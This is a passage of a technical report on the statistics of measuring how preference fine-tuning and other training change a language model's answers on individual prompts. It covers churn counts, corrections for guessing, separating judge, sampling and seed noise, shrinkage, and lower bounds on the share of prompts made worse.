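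When fewer than about 25 prompts changed, it is safer to compute the p-value directly from the coin-toss distribution. If the prompts come in groups, the standard errors again need to be clustered, and here they are computed from the scores of +1, 0 and −1.

Training can help on every prompt and still appear in these counts to have hurt on some. Suppose the model samples its answers, and training raises its chance of success from 70% to 73% on every one of the 1,000 prompts. With one answer per prompt before training and one after, the evaluator should expect about 219 newly right and 189 newly wrong prompts. To find out which success rates changed, the evaluator needs to sample repeatedly on each prompt, both before and after training.

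### Changed answers in nearly 30 trained models

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted changed answers across nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They call newly wrong answers "forgetting" and newly right ones "backward transfer". They argue that questions about knowledge are not interchangeable, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

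They compared each trained model with the model it was trained from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks that they divided into almost 100 subjects. The models could reason at length before choosing an option and sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even without training. The figures in the table are percentages of all questions, corrected for lucky guesses.

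| Model | Training | Newly wrong | Newly right | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 | 72.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning for mathematics | 21.4 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.0 |

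In the Llama model, the estimated share of questions that the model could answer correctly rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%, although about 22% of answers changed. Gains and losses also varied by subject. In mathematics, 19.3% of answers were newly right and 7.3% newly wrong, but in the small group of questions on culture, which covers sports and films, 3.9% were newly right and 25.3% newly wrong.

Other models trained from a base model (one with no instruction tuning) showed a similar pattern. They gained most in mathematics and logic and lost most in culture and general knowledge. Further pretraining on code or mathematics produced low to moderate losses and few gains elsewhere. Training an already instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples changed few answers in either direction. Results with large sets varied, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained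 them. Larger models generally lost fewer answers.

We can learn little about preference fine-tuning from these results. The 2025 version of the paper does not isolate its effect or identify which instruction-tuned models went through it. The three reinforcement learning results in the table range from almost no change to a loss of more than a fifth of all answers, so they don't show a typical effect. Harmon and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning with supervised training on reasoning examples because the two behaved similarly in their data. *Retaining by Doing* (2026), however, reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training in both Llama and Qwen models. It is the better guide to this question because it was designed to compare the two methods, whereas the released models in the table also differ in their training data and starting points.

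Tang counted the tasks on which the customer-service agent did better or worse after DPO. These counts give a z of 1.47 for retail and 1.15 for airline. Neither net change is significant, although DPO may still have had real effects on individual tasks.

Some of the newly wrong answers in the large study reflect changes in format rather than lost knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost answers mainly because it often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the checker could miss it. The prompts also differed in some comparisons, since base models saw worked examples and instruction-tuned models did not. But when Harmon and colleagues gave base models the chat prompt as well, the models trained on code appeared to forget much more, largely because they answered in the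 wrong format. Users still get a wrong answer in these cases, but the remedy is different, so an evaluator should read a sample of the newly wrong answers before describing them as lost knowledge.

The totals varied little between evaluation seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less for the newly wrong answers in the table. In the conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) specify at least three seeds for each dataset. But stable totals do not prove that training caused the changes. If sampling alone flipped 5% of answers, the total would be close to 5% with every seed, even if different questions flipped each time.

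### Subtracting lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time. If it guesses right before training and wrong after, its answer counts as newly wrong even though it was guessing both times. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the accuracy before training, $a$, the accuracy after training, $a'$, and the number of options, $k$.

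They assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky guess on average. Since a share $1-a$ of answers is wrong before training, the share of lucky guesses is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

A newly wrong answer due to chance requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. Treating these as independent, Harmon and colleagues multiply their shares:

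$$\text{newly wrong by chance} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

They subtract this from the observed share of newly wrong answers and set the result to zero if it is negative. The formula for newly right answers is identical, so the correction reduces churn but doesn't affect the net change unless one of the results is set to zero.

The paper illustrates the correction with accuracy falling from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, and states that the raw loss of 10% becomes "only about 6%". The printed formula gives 8%. The share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying this by the 30% of answers that are wrong afterwards gives 2.0%, which is subtracted from the raw loss. The conference version repeats the 6%. The mistake is in the example, not the formula, so code that implements the formula correctly will not reproduce the example's result. The example also assumes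 that no wrong answers became right, because a fall from 80% to 70% only fixes the net loss at 10%.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem. The questions a model guesses on will mostly be the same before and after training, even if each guess is a fresh random choice. The formula instead assumes that a question guessed before training is no more likely than any other to be guessed afterwards. A model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions both times would guess on 26.7% of them and get the other 73.3% right without guessing. If the two sets of guessed questions were independent, only 7.1% of all questions would be in both, so the model would have forgotten about a fifth of the answers and learned another fifth.

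By this report's own calculation, the formula subtracts too little when the model guesses on the same questions before and after training. Suppose accuracy is 80% both times and the model's knowledge does not change. The model guesses on 26.7% of questions. It gets a quarter of these right before training, and three quarters of that quarter wrong afterward, so guessing alone makes 0.267 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 5%, of all answers newly wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving 3.7% as an apparent loss of knowledge. In general, guessing on the same questions makes $(1-a)/k$ of all answers newly wrong, while the formula subtracts $(1-a)^2/(k-1)$.

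| Accuracy before and after, four options | Newly wrong by chance, by the formula | Newly wrong by chance if the same questions stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The formula accounts for all chance changes only if the model's answers are all guesses. The more questions the model can answer without guessing, the larger the share of chance changes the formula leaves out.

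Real models may also not guess randomly, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If a model chooses the same option every time it doesn't know an answer, guessing creates no changes and the formula subtracts too much. The INTELLECT-2 result suggests that the model often repeated its answers to questions it didn't know. If it had guessed afresh on those questions, and each had four options, about 3% of answers would have remained newly wrong after the correction, even without any forgetting. The reported figure is 1.3%. This check is rough because the benchmarks do not all have four options.

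Running the unchanged model on the same questions again is therefore a better way to estimate chance changes than calculating them from accuracies. The correction does not apply to ranking accuracy on fixed preference pairs, even though each pair has two options, because the ranking is computed from log-probabilities rather than guessed.

### What small net changes can hide

Changes to a prompt can also cause many gains and losses that almost cancel out. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite the instructions for two smaller models over up to three rounds, without changing the smaller models' weights. They then compared the models' answers under the original and rewritten instructions on test questions that GPT-5 had not seen.

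Of GPT-4o-mini's 393 answers on six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 31 were newly right and 23 newly wrong. In total, 54 answers changed (13.7%), but the net gain was only eight (2%). GPT-5 wrote separate instructions for each subject, and gains and losses also mostly offset each other within subjects. The net gain was one answer in both college mathematics, where 11 answers changed, and professional law, where 13 changed.

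| Test | Model | Newly right | Newly wrong | Questions | p-value, exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | 393 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | 17 | 8 | 393 | 0.11 |
| Hearsay (legal classification) | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | 49 | 1.00 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4 | 42 | 0.75 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | 42 | 0.013 |

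The p-values follow from the paper's counts but are not reported in it. On MMLU, neither model's net gain is distinguishable from zero. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the study's nine combinations of model and benchmark. Only two of the nine net changes are significant at the 5% level, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. One is on IFBench, and the other is on a privacy task, where ten answers were newly right and none newly wrong.

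Churn can also differ between methods that have almost the same average effect. In another experiment on the hearsay task, GPT-5 saw which answers its previous rewrite had changed in only one of two conditions. With this information, the answers to an average of 3.1 of the 25 feedback questions changed per round, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gains were almost equal, at 0.3 and 0.2 questions per round. Accuracy on the test questions fell by more than 5 points in both conditions, so lower churn did not make the final instructions better.

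Updates to a model's weights can have similar effects. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection by Ma, Yang and Kästner, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates to hosted models. In 87.9% of the cases where average accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

The main results on rewritten instructions come from a single seed, so they do not separate the effect of the new instructions from changes a rerun would have produced anyway. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes answers more repeatable but not identical every time. When Mitra and Mahmud ran GPT-4o-mini twice with the same instructions on the 42 IFBench questions, one result changed. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, two runs with identical instructions produced four and three correct answers. Mitra and Mahmud report no such check for MMLU.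 One change in 42 is a rate of 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 12%. If the rate for MMLU were in that interval, reruns alone could account for as few as one or two of the 54 changed answers, or for almost all of them.

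## Separating real differences between examples from noise

Random noise makes the measured effects of preference fine-tuning vary more from example to example than the true effects do. To find out how much of the variation is real, the evaluator has to repeat parts of the measurement without changing anything and see how much the results differ.

### What to repeat

| Source of chance | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
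|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Let the same checkpoint answer the same prompt again | Weights, prompt and sampling settings |
| Judge | Score the same saved response again | Response, judge version and judge's instructions |
| Training seed | Train again with a new seed | Starting model, data and training settings |

Each new response needs a new judgement, so the variation in scores across resampled responses includes the judge's noise. The variation across retrained models includes noise from the judge, response sampling and training. An evaluator can isolate each kind by subtraction, starting with the judge's noise.

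Computing the log-probabilities of fixed responses involves no sampling and no judge, so scoring each checkpoint once is enough. However, the log-probabilities still vary with the training seed. An evaluator deciding whether to release one checkpoint can ignore this variation, since users will only use that checkpoint. But a claim about what DPO does to certain examples needs results from training runs with several seeds.

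Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it does not remove the effect of a lucky or unlucky training seed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that sampling noise is independent from question to question, whereas a training seed can shift many questions at once.

### What ten samples can show

Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time both before and after training, and the evaluator samples ten answers each time. The measured success rate will still rise or fall by 40 points or more with probability 11.5%. This is because the number of right answers after training plus the number of wrong answers before it has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses. A measured rise of at least 40 points corresponds to 14 or more heads, and a fall of at least 40 points to 6 or fewer.

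In a panel of 1,000 such prompts, about 58 would appear to gain at least 40 points and another 58 to lose at least 40, although training had changed none of them. With 40 samples each time, the probability of an apparent change that large in either direction drops to about 0.05%. Measured success rates vary less for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because the variance of a success rate from $k$ samples is $p(1-p)/k$, which is largest when the true rate $p$ is 0.5.

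### Rerunning a judge on the same responses

Yorke (2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*) isolated the judge's noise by keeping the responses fixed. Each of 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult requests, had one saved response from GPT-4.1 mini and one from a baseline model, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 compared the two responses in both orders, and its verdicts were averaged to score the prompt as a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. Yorke ran the judge three times on one day with the default instructions, using the same version at a temperature of zero.

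The three overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between one run and another. These changes nearly cancelled in the score. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Close verdicts were the least stable. On a rerun, 43% of prompts with an average verdict of exactly zero changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins.

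Yorke then changed the judge's instructions and measured how many more outcomes changed than in a rerun with the same instructions. For each comparison, the study took the disagreement between the two setups and subtracted their average rerun disagreement.

| Change to the instructions | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed | Average rerun disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding help | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
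| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

For the coding description, variation between reruns accounts for more than four fifths of the changed outcomes. The instructions that put accuracy first had a clearer effect on individual prompts, even though the overall score barely changed. The two would look much the same if rerun variation were not subtracted.

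A judge can be more consistent without being better. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 changed only 5.6% of outcomes on a rerun, but it also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. The study has almost no verified correct verdicts, so it cannot show which setup was more accurate. Its 21.2% may also be unusually high, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many comparisons were close. Yorke cites another 2026 study, by Ayyagari, in which reruns of four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts.

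An evaluator of preference fine-tuning can use the same design, replacing the new instructions with the trained model. If 25% of outcomes against a baseline change after training, but rerunning the judge on the old responses also changes 21%, most of the changes after training are not evidence that training had an effect.

### How much training seeds matter

Recent studies of preference training report different amounts of variation between seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 related methods, using five seeds for each. On GSM8K, a test of school maths questions, DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. ORPO, one of the other methods, scored 4.1 points higher, but even this lead was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct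 Preference Optimization* (2026) reports much smaller standard deviations, of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is imprecise. Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO in a separate set of three runs, which had a standard deviation of only 0.61 points. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is about 0.3 to 3.8 points, so this estimate is consistent with the larger value.

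Li found that training runs with different seeds were identical because of a fault in how the seed reached PyTorch's data sampler. After fixing it, Li repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Several methods still have a spread of exactly 0.0 in the results for the smallest and largest models, probably because of the same fault. Before relying on several seeds, an evaluator should check that the runs' losses or weights differ.

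Changing the random seed used in fine-tuning can add more noise than ordinary error bars capture. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning with only the seed changed and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance those error bars are based on. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds for each of five training sequences and found that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared models before and after DPO within each of five seeds and found a gain much larger than its variation between seeds. However, the gain was smallest on Wikipedia articles, where it also varied most relative to its size.

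Runs with the same average score can also differ on individual examples. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two runs of SimPO, a relative of DPO, that both scored 57.2%. On questions with four events to reconstruct, they scored 57.0% and 55.0%. Two runs of KTO, another preference method, scored the same on six-event questions but differed by 13 correct answers on the 200 four-event ones. These are net differences, so more answers may have changed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to an image-analysis contest, compared individual items, though its fine-tuning did not use preference pairs. Two of its fine-tuned models had equal scores but disagreed on 17 of 1,000 items, and across twelve runs 6.2% of items were right in some runs and wrong in others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) proposes a measure of this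 kind of consistency, and preference studies could report such a measure alongside their averages.

### Subtracting the noise variance

Repetition shows how much noise there is, and the evaluator can then remove it from the observed spread of effects. Let $d_i$ be the measured effect on example $i$, $\tau_i$ the true effect and $e_i$ the noise:

$$d_i = \tau_i + e_i$$

The variance of a sum is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance. If the noise averages zero on every example, whatever the true effect, the covariance is zero. What remains is

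$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(d)}_{\text{observed}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\tau)}_{\text{true}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \text{Var}(e_i)}_{\text{noise}}$$

For success rates, the samples themselves provide an estimate of the noise. With $k$ answers before and $k$ after, and observed rates $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_i'$, the noise variance on one prompt is approximately

$$\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i) + \hat p_i'(1-\hat p_i')}{k-1}$$

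The denominator is $k-1$ because $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is too small on average when computed from few samples. For judge scores, the evaluator can use the variance between repeated scorings in the same way.

Suppose the observed variance of the effects is 0.08 and the noise variance is 0.05, as it would be with ten samples per example before fine-tuning and ten after, and success rates near 0.5. The true variance is then 0.03, and the true standard deviation is about 0.17. If the mean gain is 0.10 and the true effects follow a normal distribution, 72% of examples really improved, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.10/0.17, or −0.58. Using the observed variance instead would give 64%. If every example had truly gained 0.10, the same noise would make a third of them look worse.

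The subtraction is still necessary with more prompts. Wang compared models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five sampled answers to each. Without the subtraction, estimates of the true variance of the differences were off by about 70%, even in resampled panels of 2,000 questions. The noise inflates every example's contribution, so a larger panel makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

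The estimate also has error. With 100 examples, an estimate of 0.03 for the true variance has a 95% interval from about 0.008 to 0.052, and the share that improved could be between 67% and 87%, even if the evaluator knew the mean and the noise exactly. In small panels, the subtraction can give a negative number. Evaluators then usually report zero, which means only that the panel was too small or too noisy to detect a difference between examples.

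The 72% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the effects are normally distributed, because very different sets of effects can have the same mean of 0.10 and variance of 0.03.

| True effects | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 72% | 28% |
| 25% gain 0.40, the rest do not change | 25% | 0% |
| 75% gain 0.20, 25% lose 0.20 | 75% | 25% |

The variance therefore shows that effects differ between prompts, but not whether the gain is concentrated in a few prompts or is what remains after losses on some prompts offset gains on others. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs either enough samples per prompt to see the shape of the distribution of true values, or a method that estimates that distribution. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz estimator is one such method. It finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely, without assuming that the distribution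 is normal.

The same idea works when the evaluator has only two right-or-wrong answers per prompt from each model. If the success rate on a prompt is $p$ before training and $p'$ after it, an answer from the old model and one from the new model differ with probability $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. Two answers from the old model differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two from the new model with probability $2p'(1-p')$. Subtracting the average of these last two probabilities from the first leaves exactly $(p'-p)^2$, the square of the true effect.

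In case D, accuracy rose by 3 points and 15% of answers changed. If rerunning the same model changes 12% of answers, averaged over the two models, the excess churn is 0.03, which equals the mean squared effect. Subtracting the square of the mean gain, 0.0009, leaves a variance of 0.029 in the true effects, or a standard deviation of 0.17. Because excess churn averages squared effects, a value of 3% does not mean that training affected only 3% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error in the churn alone is about 0.011, so this shortcut needs a large set of prompts or several reruns.

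### Shrinkage and split halves

Variance estimates describe the panel as a whole, but an evaluator may also want the best estimate for a particular prompt. A prompt with an extreme measured effect has probably had some luck, and repeating the measurement would tend to bring it closer to the mean. Shrinkage allows for this by moving each measured effect towards the average:

$$\hat\tau_i = \bar d + B\,(d_i - \bar d), \qquad B = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

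With the variances from the worked example, $B$ is 0.03/0.08, or 0.375. A measured gain of 0.50 becomes an estimated gain of 0.25, and a measured loss of 0.30 becomes an estimated loss of 0.05. A measured loss of 0.10 becomes an estimated gain of 0.025, because most prompts improved and the measurement is too noisy to show that this one did not. If the effects are normal, the remaining uncertainty about each prompt's true effect has a standard deviation of 0.14. There is therefore about a 64% chance that the prompt with the measured loss of 0.30 truly got worse.

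If some prompts have many more samples than others, the formula should use a separate noise variance for each prompt, so that the estimates for well-measured prompts shrink less. Shrinking estimates towards the mean of a group of similar prompts can work better than shrinking them towards the overall mean, provided the evaluator chose the groups without looking at the effects.

Shrunken estimates are good for judging single prompts but not for counting how many got worse. In this example, 28% of prompts truly got worse. Counting negative measured effects would give 36%, because noise widens their spread, and counting negative shrunken estimates would give 17%, because shrinkage makes them less spread out than the true effects. To estimate the share that got worse, the evaluator should average the prompts' probabilities of having got worse or compute the share from the estimated distribution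 of true effects.

The evaluator can get $B$ without a separate estimate of the noise by training with two seeds, measuring the effect on each example in both runs, and correlating the two sets of effects. Since the noise is independent between runs, only effects common to both contribute to the covariance. A correlation of 0.375 means that these shared effects account for 37.5% of the variance in a single run. For the average of the two runs, the Spearman-Brown formula $2r/(1+r)$ gives 55%. With more seeds, the evaluator can split the runs into two equal groups and apply the same formula.

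Each run also needs its own sample of answers from the starting model, because sharing one creates false agreement between the runs. If the evaluator subtracts the score from the same ten starting answers in both runs, a score that is low by chance makes the prompt look improved in both. With success rates of 0.5 and no real effects, the measured changes in the two runs would still have a correlation of 0.5.

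When the effects on individual examples correlate weakly between seeds, the effects measured in one run may be noise, or they may be real for that checkpoint but specific to its data order. Repeated samples from the same checkpoint can distinguish these explanations because they test its effects without changing the seed.

### A lower bound on the share made worse

The best-known method for counting real losses comes from Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, tests whether larger versions of BERT, an early language model, do worse on some examples despite their higher average accuracy. For each of five sizes, they pretrained ten models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 50 models per size and task. Their main results use MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another,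 contradicts it or does neither.

When the same pretrained model was fine-tuned with two different seeds, the predictions differed on about 8% of examples, although the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. In a single comparison between the two largest sizes, the larger model did worse on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. Since changing the seed alone alters 8% of predictions, these differences could be mostly noise.

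Zhong and colleagues computed each example's accuracy over all runs of a given model size and compared the sizes. To see how large a difference chance would produce, they also split the models into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large pretrained models. Neither group has an advantage in size, so the differences between them come from noise. If many more examples show a large drop in accuracy between sizes than between the mixed groups, some of the drops between sizes must be real.

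For any threshold $t$ below zero, the result is

$$\text{share truly worse} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{share with } \hat\Delta_i \le t \;-\; \text{share with } \Delta'_i \le t\,\big]$$

Here $\hat\Delta_i$ is the measured difference on example $i$, and $\Delta'_i$ is the difference between the mixed groups. In the proof, if the larger model is not truly worse on an example, a measured drop beyond $t$ is no more likely than an equally large drop between the mixed groups, so the subtraction offsets all the false alarms. Any excess must come from examples that truly got worse, each of which adds at most one to the count.

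Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by at least 40 points from the smallest model to the largest on 4.22% of examples. In the mixed comparison, 0.35% dropped that far. The difference implies that the larger model was truly worse on at least about 3.9% of examples, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. This lower bound may be too high by up to a tenth of its value, because the best threshold was chosen after seeing the data.

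The 4% figure comes from treating the five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model as one combined prediction. Counting all 50 runs separately gave 6%, but the theorem requires independent runs, and runs that share a pretrained model are not independent. Wrong labels explain some of the losses but not all. In a blind check of examples that the small model nearly always got right and the large one nearly always got wrong, 66% of the MNLI labels were correct, compared with 86% in a control group.

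### Using the method for preference training

For preference fine-tuning, the starting model replaces the small model and the trained model replaces the large one. The evaluator trains ten models from the same starting model with different seeds and collects one answer to each prompt from each trained model, plus ten separate answers to each prompt from the starting model. Each mixed group contains five answers from the starting model and five from the trained models. If 6% of prompts lose at least 50 points in the real comparison and 1.5% do in the mixed one, training made the answers worse on at least 4.5% of prompts. Counting gains instead of losses gives a lower bound on the share that improved.

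To measure the effect beyond a control, an evaluator can use answers from ten control runs in place of the starting answers. Ten answers from each run are not 100 independent results, because answers from the same run share its training. Treating them as independent would repeat the problem of the 50 BERT models. The evaluator can instead keep one answer per run or combine each run's answers into a majority result. With only one trained checkpoint, the method still works on repeated samples, but the bound applies to that checkpoint and not to the training method.

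For fixed preference pairs, each run ranks each pair either correctly or incorrectly, so no sampling is needed. Each pair's starting ranking is the same in every run, so any variation comes from the trained models. The bound is still valid, but it doesn't account for changes in the margin that leave the ranking the same.

It is uncertain how many seeds this needs, because preference runs may vary less or more than BERT did. In Zhong and colleagues' data, fine-tuning seeds added two to eight times as much variance to individual predictions as pretraining seeds. Using one starting model for all preference runs removes only the variance from pretraining seeds.

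### Listing individual examples without too many false alarms

An evaluator who wants a list of the prompts that got worse, for instance to read the responses or collect more training data, needs to test each prompt separately, because a lower bound does not identify them. Testing 1,000 unchanged prompts at the 5% level could put about 50 of them on the list by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false entries on the list to a chosen level $q$, if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $j$ for which

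$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{N}\,q$$

and lists the prompts up to that rank. With 1,000 prompts and $q$ at 10%, a list of one prompt requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less. If 50 prompts make the list, the last of them can have a p-value as high as 0.005.

Ten samples per prompt are rarely enough to separate a real change from noise. If a prompt falls from 8 right answers in 10 to 2 in 10, Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.023. That prompt would make the list only if at least 230 of the 1,000 prompts had p-values that low. Even a prompt that fell from 9 in 10 to 1 in 10 would make the list only if at least ten other prompts had p-values as low as its own.

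Zhong and colleagues compared their bound with one based on Fisher tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If the procedure flags a share $s$ of all examples as worse at a false discovery rate of $q$, this implies that at least a share $s(1-q)$ of all examples are truly worse. The researchers chose the $q$ that maximized this bound.

| Comparison | Pretrained models per size | Mixed-group bound | Fisher and Benjamini-Hochberg |
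|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest BERT | 2 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Smallest and largest BERT | 6 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Smallest and largest BERT | 10 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Two largest BERT sizes | 10 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Having few seeds weakens the second method because it limits how small a p-value can be. With three runs before and three after, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. At a $q$ of 25%, the list would stay empty unless at least a fifth of all examples had that p-value. The mixed-group bound avoids this problem because it limits the number of changed examples without identifying them. An evaluator with a handful of runs can therefore make a sound claim about the share of losses but should treat any list as candidates to retest on fresh samples.

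Requiring an example to look worse in every seed is a poor alternative because it misses real declines. A prompt that truly got worse, and looks worse in 80% of runs, passes a five-run test only about a third of the time, and adding seeds shortens the list further. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found a related problem in research on prompts that seem to resist reinforcement learning. From the same 292 difficult prompts, the "unlearnable" set contained 74 if a prompt had to earn some reward in all five training runs, and 228 if one run was enough. Sets from single seeds contained 145 to 150.

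Chakma and colleagues also tested how best to use a fixed number of samples from a 500-million-parameter model. They labelled a prompt difficult if the model solved it no more than about 10% of the time, then repeated the procedure. They measured agreement as the number of prompts labelled difficult both times divided by the number labelled difficult at least once. Agreement was 0.88 when they estimated the solve rate from all 128 answers together, and 0.79 when they split the answers into four blocks and required the prompt to meet the threshold in every block. Pooling the samples before applying the threshold is better because it uses the exact counts instead of four yes-or-no decisions.

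### Item-level treatment-effect models

A single statistical model can jointly estimate the average effect, the spread of true effects and the effect on each example. Education researchers use such models because a teaching programme may help with some test questions more than others. A course on fractions, for example, may raise scores on fraction questions and leave geometry scores unchanged. In preference fine-tuning, prompts correspond to test questions and training runs to students.

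Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if run $j$ answers prompt $i$ correctly, and let $T_j$ be 1 for a preference-trained run and 0 for a control run. The model is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1) = \theta_j + b_i + \zeta_i T_j, \qquad \theta_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The term $\theta_j$ is the run's general ability, $b_i$ is how easy the prompt is, and $\varepsilon_j$ is chance variation between runs. Preference training changes the log-odds by $\beta_1$ on an average prompt and by $\beta_1 + \zeta_i$ on prompt $i$. Statisticians call $\zeta_i$ a random slope because the model treats differences between prompts in the effect of $T_j$ as draws from a distribution.

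The standard deviation of the slopes, $\sigma_\zeta$, measures how much the true effects vary from prompt to prompt, excluding noise. If $\beta_1$ is 0.4 and $\sigma_\zeta$ is 0.5, the effects on 95% of prompts lie between about −0.6 and 1.4, and 79% of prompts improve. This range applies to new prompts of the same kind as well as to those in the panel. The model also estimates the correlation between $b_i$ and $\zeta_i$, which is positive if easy prompts gain more than difficult ones.

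The same gain in log-odds produces different gains in percentage points, depending on the starting success rate. A log-odds gain of 0.4 raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 95% only to 96.6%. An evaluator could therefore find large differences between prompts in percentage points but none in log-odds, using the same data. Percentage points are easier to relate to users' experience, while log-odds help to show whether training favoured some prompts beyond what their starting success rates would explain.

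The usual version of the statistical model assumes that $b_i$ and $\zeta_i$ are normally distributed, which would be wrong if 5% of prompts gained a lot and the rest nothing. It also assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, and that answers are independent after accounting for the run and the prompt. It needs extra terms if prompts share a template or if a run answers the same prompt several times, because those answers are not independent. With one trained model and one control, the statistical model cannot separate the average effect of training from the chance difference between two runs, and with three of each it estimates that difference poorly.

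For a judge's scores or per-token margins, the evaluator can use the same model without the logit. If every prompt has the same number of samples, the result should be close to what simply subtracting the variances gives. The model is more useful when sample sizes are uneven or when the evaluator wants to account for variation across seeds, prompts and repeated judgements at once.

### Dividing a budget between prompts, samples and seeds

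Suppose an evaluator scores $N$ prompts with $k$ answers each in every one of $S$ training runs, and has measured the starting model so often that its noise is negligible. The variance of the estimated mean effect is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run} \times \text{prompt}}}{NS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{NSk}$$

The four variances measure shifts of a whole run, true differences between prompts, differences in how a seed affects particular prompts, and noise in a single answer and its judgement. Only adding seeds reduces the first term. If the standard deviation between whole runs is 2 points, the standard error for the effect of the training method is at least 2 points with one seed, even with a million prompts, and at least 1 point with four seeds.

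With a fixed number of answers, measuring the effects of one checkpoint means choosing between more prompts and more samples per prompt. The table assumes 10,000 answers from the starting model and 10,000 from the trained one, success rates near 0.5, and a true variance of 0.03 in the effect across prompts.

| Prompts × answers per prompt | Standard error of the mean effect | Standard error of the true variance | Noise in one prompt's effect (standard deviation) |
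|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 2 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
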